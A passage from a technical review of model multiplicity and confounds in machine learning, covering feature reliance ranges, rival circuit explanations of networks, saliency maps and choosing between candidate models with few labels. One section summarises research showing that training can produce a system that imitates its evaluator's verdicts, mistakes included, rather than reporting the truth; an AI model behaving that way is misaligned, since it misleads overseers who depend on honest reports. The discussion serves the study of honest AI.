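If the lower end is well above 1, every near-optimal model relies on the feature. If the upper end is close to 1, none of them relies on it much. If the range starts near 1 and extends far above it, some near-optimal models rely heavily on the feature and others hardly use it.

We can work out the range for the two-feature example by hand. The ratio is undefined if the original loss is zero, so we assume that noise flips 5% of the labels. The inputs are spread evenly over the two quarters of the square where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and rules A, B and C are each wrong in 5% of cases. If an analyst scrambles x₁, rule A is right half the time, so its reliance on x₁ is 0.5/0.05 = 10. Rule B's loss does not change. For rule C, the scrambled x₁ has the wrong sign half the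 time and is larger in absolute value than x₂ in half of those cases, so the rule gives the wrong sign in 25% of cases. With label noise, its loss is 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.275.

| | Reliance on x₁ | Reliance on x₂ | Reliance on both, scrambled as a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Rule B | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Rule C | 5.5 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Range over all accurate linear rules | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 | 10 to 10 |

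The range for the pair shows that every accurate rule needs at least one of the two features, though the data do not determine which. The separate ranges alone could suggest that both features are dispensable, because for each one, some accurate rule ignores it. Fisher and colleagues define reliance for both single features and groups, so an analyst can compute both kinds of range. But two kidney tests could produce the same table as an animal and its usual background, so the ranges do not distinguish redundant measurements from rival causes.

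The result also depends on how a feature is scrambled. Ordinary scrambling creates inputs with opposite signs, which never occur in these data. Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which measures reliance on information that only one feature supplies. In the example, it would exchange x₁ only between points with the same x₂. The sign of x₁ would then never change, so all three rules would have a reliance of 1 on both features. That is correct, because neither feature adds information to the other, but the result no longer distinguishes the rules.

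On real data, comparing a few models can only give a minimum width for the range. In the credit data described at the start, reliance on revolving debt ran from 1.00 to 1.23 among four of the best models. Finding the exact ends of the range requires searching the whole set of near-optimal models. Fisher and colleagues gave procedures for doing this with linear and kernel models, but in 2018 the problem was still open for neural networks.

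They applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The formula is secret, so they fitted a flexible class of models to the published scores and calculated how much a model could rely on race and sex while still predicting the scores well. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This reasoning works even if COMPAS is outside the class, as long as at least one good model in the class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company could verify. Still, the conclusion is a good example of one that holds despite underdetermination, because it concerns the upper end of the range of possible reliance and so does not depend on picking one model.

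### The Rashomon importance distribution

The ranges can be unstable. Rudin and colleagues point out that replacing a single observation can change an estimate of importance. In the bootstrap experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, the range for one feature ran from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, where 0 means no importance. An analyst would conclude from the first sample that some good models don't need the feature, but from the second that they all do.

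Donnelly and colleagues therefore combine the samples into a *Rashomon importance distribution*. For feature j and any value k, it is

RID_j(k) = average over samples b of [ number of models in R_b whose importance for j is at most k ] / [ number of models in R_b ]

R_b is the set of near-optimal models for bootstrap sample b. Suppose one sample has ten near-optimal models, of which four give the feature an importance of at most 0.2, and another has 10,000, of which 1,000 do. The shares are 0.4 and 0.1, so the distribution's value at 0.2 is their average, 0.25. Pooling all 10,010 models would give 0.10, because nearly all of them come from the second sample. An analyst can use the distribution to find the average importance or the interval that contains the middle half of the values.

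This makes importance estimates more reproducible, but it does not give the probability that a feature matters in the world. It counts models, so a rule that can be written as four trees counts four times. To connect the distribution with the process that generated the data, Donnelly and colleagues also assume that models whose losses are close to that process's loss rely on features in a similar way. They argue that this assumption is realistic for linear and additive models, among others. But like Li's assumption about accuracy and truth, it fails in the two-feature example, even with linear rules. Resampling can't help, because no sample contains a point where the two features have opposite signs.

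They used the method to look for genes associated with a high HIV load in human T cells. It highlighted LINC00486, which researchers had not previously studied in connection with HIV. An association that persists across many samples and many good models is a better lead than one from a single model, but showing that the gene affects the virus still requires an experiment.

### Several explanations of one network

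The same problem can arise when researchers explain a single trained network, even though they can look inside it and run any experiment on it. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to reverse-engineer a network by finding which of its parts produce a behaviour and what algorithm those parts carry out. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's units and connections that reproduces the behaviour.

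Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, for example:

(x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂)

(x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₂ AND NOT x₁)

The formulas always give the same result, but their intermediate steps can differ. When both inputs are 1, the two bracketed steps in the first formula are both 1, and those in the second are both 0. A claim that the network uses one of these formulas is therefore a claim about its internal states.

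The researchers searched in two ways. In one, they tested each possible circuit by removing the rest of the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR without error. They then looked for logic gates that matched the activity of each circuit's units, and found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. In the other search, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that could stand for each algorithm's steps. They required that overwriting those units with values from another input change the output exactly as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

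These totals overstate how much the explanations differ. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they use different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By that standard, adding one useless connection to a circuit produces an incompatible explanation. But however the explanations are counted, both algorithms passed a strict causal test in the same network.

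As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

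A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones was too big to search completely, so the researchers examined only its last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

### Do different circuits do different things?

Two studies from 2026 examined this question in language models and reached opposite answers. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence. After "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", the correct next word is D. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixed control set. They used ACDC to find circuits, a program that removes connections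 one at a time if removing them hardly changes the output. Three runs for each combination of model and word set gave 75 circuits.

Connections that appeared in only one band's circuits were useful for all bands, even though the circuits looked specialised. Two circuits from different bands shared 37% to 76% of their combined connections on average, depending on the model. When the researchers added the connections unique to one band to the common core, meaning the connections common to all conditions, accuracy on the other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as on the band they came from. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common core and the full circuits, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was unreliable. In the four larger models, the researchers also replaced the network's internal state for one prompt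 with its state for a prompt from another band, and the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time.

Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of them, separate experiments confirmed that the two tasks used different parts of the network. Circuits for the same task worked almost perfectly on each other's test data, while connections specific to one task did not help with the other. This control makes their negative result much more convincing, although it used small networks trained for the purpose.

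Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, instead varied seven settings of the analysis, including the search objective and the measure of success, using choices that a competent analyst could defend. The network, GPT-2 small, had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Paul sat down, and Paul passed the salt to" with the right name. Of the 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act.

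Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the behaviour comes from a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) was that it comes from a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Differences in circuit size account for much of the disagreement. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random circuits.

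Half of all pairs of circuits shared no more than 4% of their combined connections, and Mahale argues that they do not do the same thing either. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of examples. Circuits with these accuracies would agree on about 59.7% by chance, so Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only

(0.603 − 0.597) / (1 − 0.597) ≈ 0.015

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
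|---|---|---|
| Network | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What varied | Words in the prompts | Settings of the analysis |
| Search method | Removing connections one at a time | Ranking connections by estimated effect |
| Accuracy of the circuits | At least 80% of the full network's, except in the smallest model | 51% to 95% on average, depending on size |
| Main test of function | Whether connections and internal states work on other inputs | Whether circuits are right on the same examples |
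| Result | Mostly interchangeable | Agreement close to chance |

The tests measure different things. Kappa depends on whether two circuits make their mistakes on the same examples. Makou and colleagues also measured agreement, and their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models. These circuits were about 88% to 96% accurate, and two circuits with that accuracy would agree on 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were independent. The agreement figure therefore adds little to their case, which rests on the transfer and replacement experiments. Mahale did not run such experiments on the GPT-2 circuits.

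Many of Mahale's circuits are also too inaccurate to count as rival explanations. About a third had only ten connections, and circuits of that size were right on roughly half the examples. The search method may be partly responsible. When Makou and colleagues tested a method from the same family against ACDC at matched circuit sizes, its accuracy in the four larger models was 2% to 15%, compared with 88% to 96% for ACDC. However, even Mahale's largest circuits, which were 95% accurate, had a kappa below 0.05, so they fail on different examples. They fail so rarely, though, that these differences could come from how the analysis disables the rest of the network.

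Both findings can therefore be true, because changing the words in a prompt may leave the mechanism unchanged, while changing the method of analysis produces a different account of it. A fairer comparison would test whether parts are interchangeable between accurate circuits of equal size that analysts had found with different settings. Mahale plans a replication on Pythia-160m, which would remove one difference between the studies but keep the same task and settings.

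### Groups of neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined a popular kind of demonstration, in which researchers change a model's answer by altering a small group of its neurons. In one such demonstration, the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a large language model, which then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz wrote 20 questions with an intermediate step of this kind and studied those that three smaller models could answer.

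For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. The model then preferred the intermediate answer for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. The smallest subset that changed the preference ranged from one to eight neurons. Among the questions where replacing all 12 worked, either of two subsets with no neuron in common could change the preference in 3 of 10 for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

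Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. Yavuz measured confidence by the *margin*, the difference between the model's scores for the correct answer and the intermediate one. Separate subsets existed for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4 and for 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results and calls the finding exploratory.

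Simple arithmetic could produce the same pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. With a margin of 4.5, any five neurons change the preference, and the group contains two separate sets of five. With a margin of 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and two separate sets of eight would need 16, but the group has only 12. The real effects were close to additive, so a confident answer does not have to come from a more unified mechanism.

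Evidence that neurons affect an answer also doesn't establish that they are the mechanism that produces it. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities, and the margin fell by 27%. Setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons their values from questions about other capitals, the margin hardly changed. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so although the answer depended on them, there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

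### A threat or a resource

Rudin and colleagues see the variety of good models mainly as an opportunity. If a complex class has many near-optimal models and a simpler class contains a close approximation of each, some simple models will be near-optimal too. On the credit data, a decision tree with seven leaves was about 72% accurate, close to the accuracy of boosted trees and neural networks. A complete list of good models also lets users add a requirement after seeing a model, for example that predicted risk never falls as debt rises. Rudin and colleagues make this case mainly for noisy tabular data, where the evidence for accurate simple models is strongest.

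The argument is persuasive for people who need an acceptable prediction model, because they can choose one that meets their own requirements. It does not help people find out why the outcomes happen. If an accurate model ignores race, accurate prediction does not require race, but race may still have influenced the outcomes in the records. Developers can also use this freedom to pick the model with the most presentable explanation.

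The variety is a problem for auditors and scientists, who want to know which explanation is correct. A regulator who receives one account of a network cannot tell whether another competent analyst would have filed the opposite account. Mahale proposes that analysts declare every defensible setting, run them all, and file a statement only if enough of the runs support it. The GPT-2 statements would fail, since the most common one had 41.1% support and even the loosest proposed standard requires 80%. The test would expose claims that depend on the choice of setting, but a statement could still pass because all the settings share the same bias.

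Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, or whether it is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. They draw a comparison to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions. The comparison fits explanations that agree on every case anyone cares about, but not rules A and B, which make opposite predictions as soon as the two features separate.

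Another response is to design the network so that part of its explanation is fixed in advance. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B at the company Guide Labs and described it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Like the concept bottleneck models described earlier, it bases its output on named concepts, from a library of more than 33,000, but it adds a remainder for whatever those concepts don't cover. Each word's score is exactly the sum of these contributions, so nobody has to infer this last step afterwards. By the company's own evaluation, its average benchmark score is within about 10% of similar models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. But an ordinary network still computes the concepts, and a second training run could reach similar accuracy while using concepts differently, as the ten concept models of Feng and colleagues did for images.

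## Why accuracy and visual inspection do not settle the choice

Scientists can publish several candidate explanations, but a hospital or a bank has to run one model. Developers usually choose by validation accuracy, or they look at what each model relies on and keep the one that seems sensible. Neither method is reliable when the data contain a confound and nobody has labeled which features a model should rely on.

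### Validation data

Developers usually set aside a random part of the data set for validation, so any confound in the training data is also in the validation data. Lee and colleagues point out that predictions on such data, held-out or not, cannot distinguish between near-optimal models.

A model that relies on an imperfect confound can even be more accurate on validation data than one that relies on the intended feature. Suppose 98% of the photographs show the animal on its usual background, so a model that looks at the background errs on 2%. A model that looks at the animal errs on 3%, because some animals are partly hidden. On 10,000 validation photographs, the background model makes about 200 mistakes and the animal model about 300, a gap far too large to be chance. The analyst therefore keeps the background model, and a larger validation set would only increase their confidence in that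 choice. In a zoo, where the background carries no information about the animal, the background model would be right half the time, while the animal model would still be right on about 97% of photographs.

Lee and colleagues conclude that an analyst with only such data should spread belief over as much of the near-optimal set as possible. That is a good reason to train several candidates, but it does not help an analyst who must choose one.

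### Oracles in published results

Papers on these methods usually report the accuracy of the best candidate, which researchers identify using information that a user would not have. In the 2017 experiments on find-another-explanation, the good round stood out only because the test images had random swatches. Benoit and colleagues explicitly assume an oracle that picks the best available candidate, and they score the candidates on data in which the confound is uninformative. They study training by itself because no selection method can help if training has not produced a good candidate. This is a sound way to compare training methods, but the resulting accuracy is an upper limit on what a user can expect.

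The gap between the best candidate's score and the score a user can expect can be large. If one candidate is 90% accurate in the new conditions and the other 50%, the paper reports 90%, but a user who picks at random gets 70% on average. With one 90% candidate and four 50% candidates, that average is 58%. Adding a candidate to a set cannot lower its best score but can lower its average, so comparisons based on the best score favour large sets.

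Teney and colleagues published results that show how much their oracle contributes. The table gives accuracy for collections of 64 models on the activity photographs and on PACS, the benchmark with four picture styles.

| Task | Training | Typical model | All 64 combined | Best on the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | Ordinary | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Activities | With gradient penalty | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |
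| PACS | Ordinary | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.9% |
| PACS | With gradient penalty | 82.9% | 82.5% | 84.2% |

On the activities, choosing the best of 64 ordinary models by their test results gains 2.9 points over a typical one, more than the 2.4 points that the penalty adds to a typical model. The last column does not apply to a user without test labels. The penalty still helps in the other two columns, but Teney and colleagues warn against expecting this elsewhere. The penalty pushes models towards more complex rules, which happen to work better on these photographs.

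Papers that train a single model can also rely on an oracle without declaring it. Teney and colleagues cite a review by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in which methods for generalising across picture styles lost their advantage once the reviewers stopped tuning them on results from the new conditions. The reviewers recommend that every method come with a way of selecting a model. Teney and colleagues reply that researchers can study training and selection separately, and that single-model methods have also been through a selection, since a method that fails on the test set rarely gets published. The reply is fair, and an oracle that researchers declare does less harm than one they don't notice. But the reviewers' recommendation matters more to users, because they have to choose a model.

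### When every label is correct

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can learn the wrong rule even when its training labels are always correct. They study how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including its beliefs about *latent* facts, which its developers cannot observe.

In one example, a system learns to judge whether code is correct. An engineer labels the training snippets and never makes a mistake. A policy of reporting whether the code is correct fits these labels, but so does a policy of reporting what the engineer would conclude. The two policies give different answers only for code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training data contain no such code.

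In slightly simplified form, the two policies pursue different goals:

U = 1 if D = Y, otherwise 0

Ũ = 1 if D = E, otherwise 0

D is the system's answer, Y is the fact, and E is the evaluator's verdict. If E equals Y throughout training, the two goals, U and Ũ, reward the same answers. The proof concerns a system that is optimal for Ũ in every situation. In training it is also optimal for U, so the developers have no grounds for rejecting it, but it will answer wrongly wherever the evaluator would. Y and E correspond to x₁ and x₂ in the two-feature example, and E is a confound with a spurious ratio of 1 in training.

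A companion theorem covers an evaluator who does make mistakes in training. If the system can learn to predict those mistakes, every system that is optimal in training imitates the evaluator, because copying the mistakes earns more reward than giving correct answers. Similarly, in Decoy MNIST, a network that used the swatches scored higher in training than one that used the digits.

The result about perfect labels is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It establishes that training *may* produce the imitator, without saying how often, and it depends on several assumptions:

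- The training method is indifferent, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any system that is optimal in the training situations.
- The evaluator never errs in training but does err in at least one situation outside it.
- The feedback depends only on the system's answers and on what the developers can observe, not on the system's internal workings.
- The developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, and each question asks for the value of one of them.
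- The system is not mistaken about what it observes.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world, an assumption they call overly optimistic. The companion theorem requires further conditions, including that the system's answers do not change the environment they describe.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that training does not favor any one of the equally accurate policies. Real training strongly favors some solutions. For example, every ordinary network trained on the collages used the digit. The theorem would not apply to a method that favored honest policies, but the developers could not confirm that they had such a method by counting correct answers in training, because the imitator gives the same answers.

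### Heat maps that look right

Unlike accuracy, visual inspection takes into account which parts of the input a model responds to. For images, the usual tool is a *saliency map*, a heat map of the regions that matter most for a prediction. Grad-CAM is a common way to compute one.

Lee and colleagues show that visual inspection can be convenient. They trained two heads on images that join a handwritten digit to a vehicle. For one randomly chosen training image, Grad-CAM highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other, so they could select the vehicle head without any new labels. However, they knew the vehicle was the right feature because the benchmark defines it that way, and someone who did not know this could not tell from two equally tidy maps which head to choose.

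They also suggest comparing the maps automatically with the object outlines that some image collections include. This would work for cows and camels, because the class names make clear that the labels refer to animals. For the joined images, an outline of the vehicle would not establish that the labels refer to vehicles. Inspection is therefore most useful when most people know what the labels mean, and much less useful for tissue samples or gene measurements.

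A map can also look right without depending on what the model has learned. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats a warning from Adebayo and colleagues that a map resembling the output of an edge detector can look coherent but be unrelated to the decision. Such a map would outline the cow in a photograph even if the network used the grass to classify the image. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that replaces the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the deepest, and compares each new map with the original. If the map stays the same after all the weights have been replaced, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. When *Disentangling Visual Transformers* applied the test to its own image classifier, randomising all the blocks changed the maps considerably. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because a map can depend on the weights and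 still rank the features wrongly.

Even a faithful saliency map shows which regions of an image affect a model's prediction, but not which features in those regions the model uses. If the map highlights one side of a chest X-ray, the model could be using signs of a collapsed lung or the presence of a chest drain.

Some confounds do not appear in the inspected image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which the training images contained an artificial patch that the network could use as a shortcut. The researchers ran Grad-CAM on a test image that the network misclassified, but the map could not reveal the patch because that image did not have one. For example, a network that relies on a patch to recognize dogs might misclassify a dog without one as a cat, and the map would highlight some part of the dog. The researchers exposed the shortcut by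 finding the training images, and the regions within them, that had most influenced the prediction.

Looking at maps one at a time is also slow. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes SpRAy, a method that groups the heat maps of many images by similarity so that people can examine the unusual groups. For instance, it revealed that photographers' watermarks influenced the detection of horses. A person still has to decide whether an unusual group reflects a confound or a valid way to recognise the class. The method also relies on the model processing confounded images differently from clean ones, so there is no unusual group to find if all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand.

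### What viewers' ratings measure

People may find a map convincing without being able to choose the better model from it. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports a study with 65 graduate students who had at least a year of experience in computer vision. The students saw three gradient maps for each of 20 test images from a clothing collection and CIFAR-10. The maps came from a network with ordinary training, a network trained to resist adversarial examples, and one that also had a smoothing step. Without knowing which network had produced each map, the students rated on a five-point scale whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. At the end they saw the three maps side by side and picked the most comprehensible.

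These questions measure satisfaction. The students did not have to find a confound or predict which network would do better in new conditions. A crisp map highlighting a patch of grass could deserve a high sufficiency rating because it makes the model's reason obvious, and a viewer who expects grass behind a cow might trust it too. A direct test would show viewers the maps of a sound model and a confounded one, without revealing the confound, and count how often they chose the sound one. Guessing would succeed half the time, so viewers would have to do clearly better than that before anyone relied on them to make the choice.

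### The asthma rule

The best-known success of inspection is the discovery that a pneumonia model treated asthma as protective. The model predicted death from pneumonia, although Ross and colleagues describe it as predicting return to hospital. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) covered pneumonia risk and 30-day readmission as separate predictions, which may explain the confusion.

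Caruana (2017) dates the episode to a mid-1990s study that aimed to separate patients who could go home with antibiotics from those who needed a hospital bed. The researchers compared several kinds of model, and neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate model, made up of readable rules, included the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

The modellers noticed the problem before the doctors did. According to the abstract of the AAAS talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, nobody needs medical training to question such a rule. The modellers asked the doctors at the next project meeting, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the records, caused by the extra care that patients with asthma received. The team judged the neural network unsafe to use on patients and used logistic regression instead, which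 was less accurate.

Inspection corrected a choice that accuracy alone would have got wrong. This was possible because one model was readable and people already believed that asthma is dangerous. The neural network was trained on the same records and had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could have found it by inspecting the network. The belief about asthma did not come from the records, and the doctors' explanation required the kind of expert knowledge that is missing when nobody can mark the right reasons.

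The case still supports inspection, because people can often reject an absurd rule even if they could not have marked the right features beforehand. But they notice only confounds that contradict their beliefs. Suppose doctors had treated older patients less aggressively, so the records made old age look more dangerous than it is. A rule that risk rises steeply with age would have seemed sensible, and nobody would have raised it at the meeting. Most people have no expectations about which genes should matter, so they would not notice a wrong rule based on a list of genes.

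### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

Simplicity does not show which of two equally accurate rules will keep working when conditions change, because a confound can be a very simple rule that works perfectly until then. Average colour separates grass from sand with a single threshold, whereas recognising a cow from any angle takes a far more complicated boundary. Many analysts would choose the simpler rule to protect against overfitting, since a complicated rule can fit accidents of the training sample, but a held-out test already checks for that.

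Under Bayes' rule, a preference for simplicity can decide between two rules that fit the data equally well. The preference is commonly expressed by halving a rule's prior probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. If the background rule takes 10 bits and the animal rule takes 30, the prior odds favour the background rule by 2²⁰, or about a million to one. More confounded data doesn't change those odds, because both rules fit it equally well.

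Which rule counts as simpler can also depend on how the analyst records the data. In the two-feature example, rule A uses only x₁, while rule C uses the sum of x₁ and x₂. If the analyst had recorded u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂ instead, rule C would be the sign of u, and rule A would be the sign of u + v. Both rules would make the same predictions as before, but C would need only one feature and A would need two.

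Teney and colleagues argue that simplicity becomes less trustworthy as tasks get harder, because more of the possible confounds are then simpler than the right rule. They mention language research that goes further and treats any simple correlation in a data set as probably spurious. They consider this useful for some tasks but reject it as a general rule, along with every other method meant to choose among models for all tasks without further data. For example, on their own photographs of activities, the more complex models were better at recognising what people were doing. But someone could have used the same photographs and labels to train a model to recognise places, and then a simple rule based on the background would have been right.

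## Gathering evidence that separates the candidates

Evidence can separate two candidates only if they predict different results for something an analyst can observe. One labelled photograph of a cow on sand is enough to separate a candidate that relies on the animal from one that relies on the background. The easiest evidence to gather is usually a few outcome labels on inputs where the candidates disagree. Labelled data from other places or times take more effort to gather, but can expose a confound that nobody suspected. Experiments that change a feature in the world tend to take the most effort, and are necessary only for claims about cause and effect.

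### Labels on disagreement points

DivDis trains several heads to disagree on unlabelled inputs, and its second stage chooses one of them. Lee and colleagues score each unlabelled input x by how far apart the heads' predictions are:

Σ_{i≠j} | f_i(x) − f_j(x) |

*Active querying* means labeling the m inputs with the highest disagreement scores and keeping the head that is most accurate on them. For example, a photograph ranks higher if two heads give "cow" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.02 than if they give it 0.55 and 0.45.

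The alternative is *random querying*, which labels a random subset. Analysts can collect random labels before training, but many of them will be for inputs where the heads agree. On images that join a digit to a vehicle, one actively chosen label was enough to find the better head, while random querying worked with 32 labels.

Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels, but they also tried between 4 and 128 on the versions of Waterbirds and CelebA in which the confound predicts every training label. With 4 labels, DivDis beat two methods that had 128. One added labelled examples from the missing subgroups to the training data. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting, retrained only the last layer of an ordinary network on a balanced set of labelled examples. DivDis had the advantage of unlabelled inputs from the new conditions, but a large gap is still plausible because choosing between two trained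 heads takes much less information than training a network to follow a new rule.

DivDis also did well on Camelyon17, a set of tumour images with no deliberately added confound. It was 90.4% accurate on images from a hospital outside the training data. Five other methods that use unlabelled images scored between 67.7% and 86.7%.

### How many labels are enough

With two candidates and two classes, exactly one candidate is right at each disagreement point. Suppose the better candidate is right on 90% of these points. An analyst labels a few of them at random and keeps the candidate that is right more often. With one label, this picks the worse candidate 10% of the time. With three labels, the worse candidate wins if it is right on at least two:

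3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The risk falls quickly when one candidate is much better, but slowly when the two are close:

| Labels on disagreement points | Wrong choice if the better candidate is right on 90% | Wrong choice if it is right on 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 32% |
| 15 | less than 0.01% | 21% |

A result near 60% is also a warning that neither candidate follows the right rule.

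Finding disagreement points takes little effort, because it requires only the candidates' predictions. Labelling at random is much less efficient. If the candidates disagree on 5% of inputs, getting five informative labels takes about 100 random ones on average. About 12% of the time, 100 random inputs would include two disagreement points or fewer. More generally, getting k informative labels takes an average of about k/(1 − r) random ones, where r is the spurious ratio, which Benoit and colleagues define as the share of inputs on which the confounded and true rules agree.

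Lee and colleagues prove that, to choose the best of N heads with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to label

m = 2( ln 2N − ln δ ) / Δ²

random inputs, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. In the example, Δ is 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.04. For δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 5,500 labels, far more than the roughly 100 in the calculation above. It is so cautious because it bounds each head's error separately, although inputs on which both heads agree cannot favour either. If the analyst draws only from the disagreement points, Δ rises to 0.8 and the formula gives 14.

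The formula does not apply to active querying, because the highest-scoring inputs are not a random sample. Nearly all of them might come from one faulty camera, for example, and the head that does best on them could do worse elsewhere. Drawing at random from all the disagreement points avoids this problem and still wastes no labels.

### Larger sets of candidates

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduces CODA, a method for choosing among many models. CODA estimates how often each model predicts each class when a given class is the true one. From these estimates, it calculates the probability that each model is the most accurate. It then selects the input whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. A person labels that input, and CODA updates its estimates. Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks with images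 or text. In more than half, it needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one percentage point of the best, and in more than 80% it needed fewer than 100.

CODA's initial estimates come from the models' consensus, which can be misleading when candidates share a confound. If three of four candidates use the background, the consensus labels a cow on sand a camel, and the one model that recognises the animal is initially ranked last. Labels can correct this ranking, but the analyst may need more of them.

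With sparse decision trees, new labels can remove candidates altogether. *REALITrees* recalculates the full list of near-optimal trees after each label, then selects the input on which their weighted votes are most evenly split. It tracks progress with an effective committee size:

exp( −Σ_h w_h ln w_h )

Here w_h is the weight of tree h. Four trees with equal weights give a value of 4, and the value approaches 1 as one tree takes nearly all the weight. The value measures the variety of trees, not of rules.

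### Using the labels that already exist

If candidates output probabilities, the existing labels may be enough to correct one of them. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) proves that if two models differ substantially on many cases, those cases include a group on which the data contradict at least one model. Suppose one model gives a group of borrowers an average default risk of 40% and another gives 20%. Whatever share of the group defaulted, at least one model is off by 10 percentage points or more. If 22% defaulted, the first model is clearly wrong about this group.

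*Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) explains the argument by dividing the cases of disagreement into those where the first model's prediction is higher and those where the second's is. At least one of these groups must be fairly large, and on it at least one model must be wrong by at least half the disagreement. The Reconcile algorithm, described in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024), uses this fact to correct the models. In each round, it multiplies each group's share of the cases by the square of each model's average error on that group. It then finds the model and group with the largest product, corrects that model on that group, and repeats until the models rarely disagree.

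In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), two classifiers count as comparably accurate if their mean squared errors differ by at most 0.05. They disagree significantly if their predictions differ by more than 0.2 on at least 5% of cases.

Reconcile needs labelled cases on which the models disagree. In the two-feature example, where rule A uses the sign of x₁ and rule B the sign of x₂, the training data contain no such cases, so there is nothing to correct. Models that agree after correction can still rely on different features.

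### When the labels themselves need an expert

Anyone can label a photo of a cow on sand, but labeling a chest X-ray of a patient without a drain takes a radiologist. Labeling the X-ray is still easier than marking which parts of the image should matter. Other labels only require waiting. A lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have.

Sometimes the necessary label does not exist. To choose between the two explanations of the pneumonia records, analysts would need outcomes for patients with asthma who received ordinary care, but hospitals had given patients with asthma extra care.

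A labeller can also make mistakes on the same inputs where the candidates disagree. In the coding example from Friedl and colleagues, the two policies disagree only on code whose faults the engineer misses. The engineer's labels on that code would favour the wrong policy every time, and collecting more of them would make the wrong choice look more certain. The labels have to come from a source that misses different faults, such as running the code on many inputs.

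### Data from other places and times

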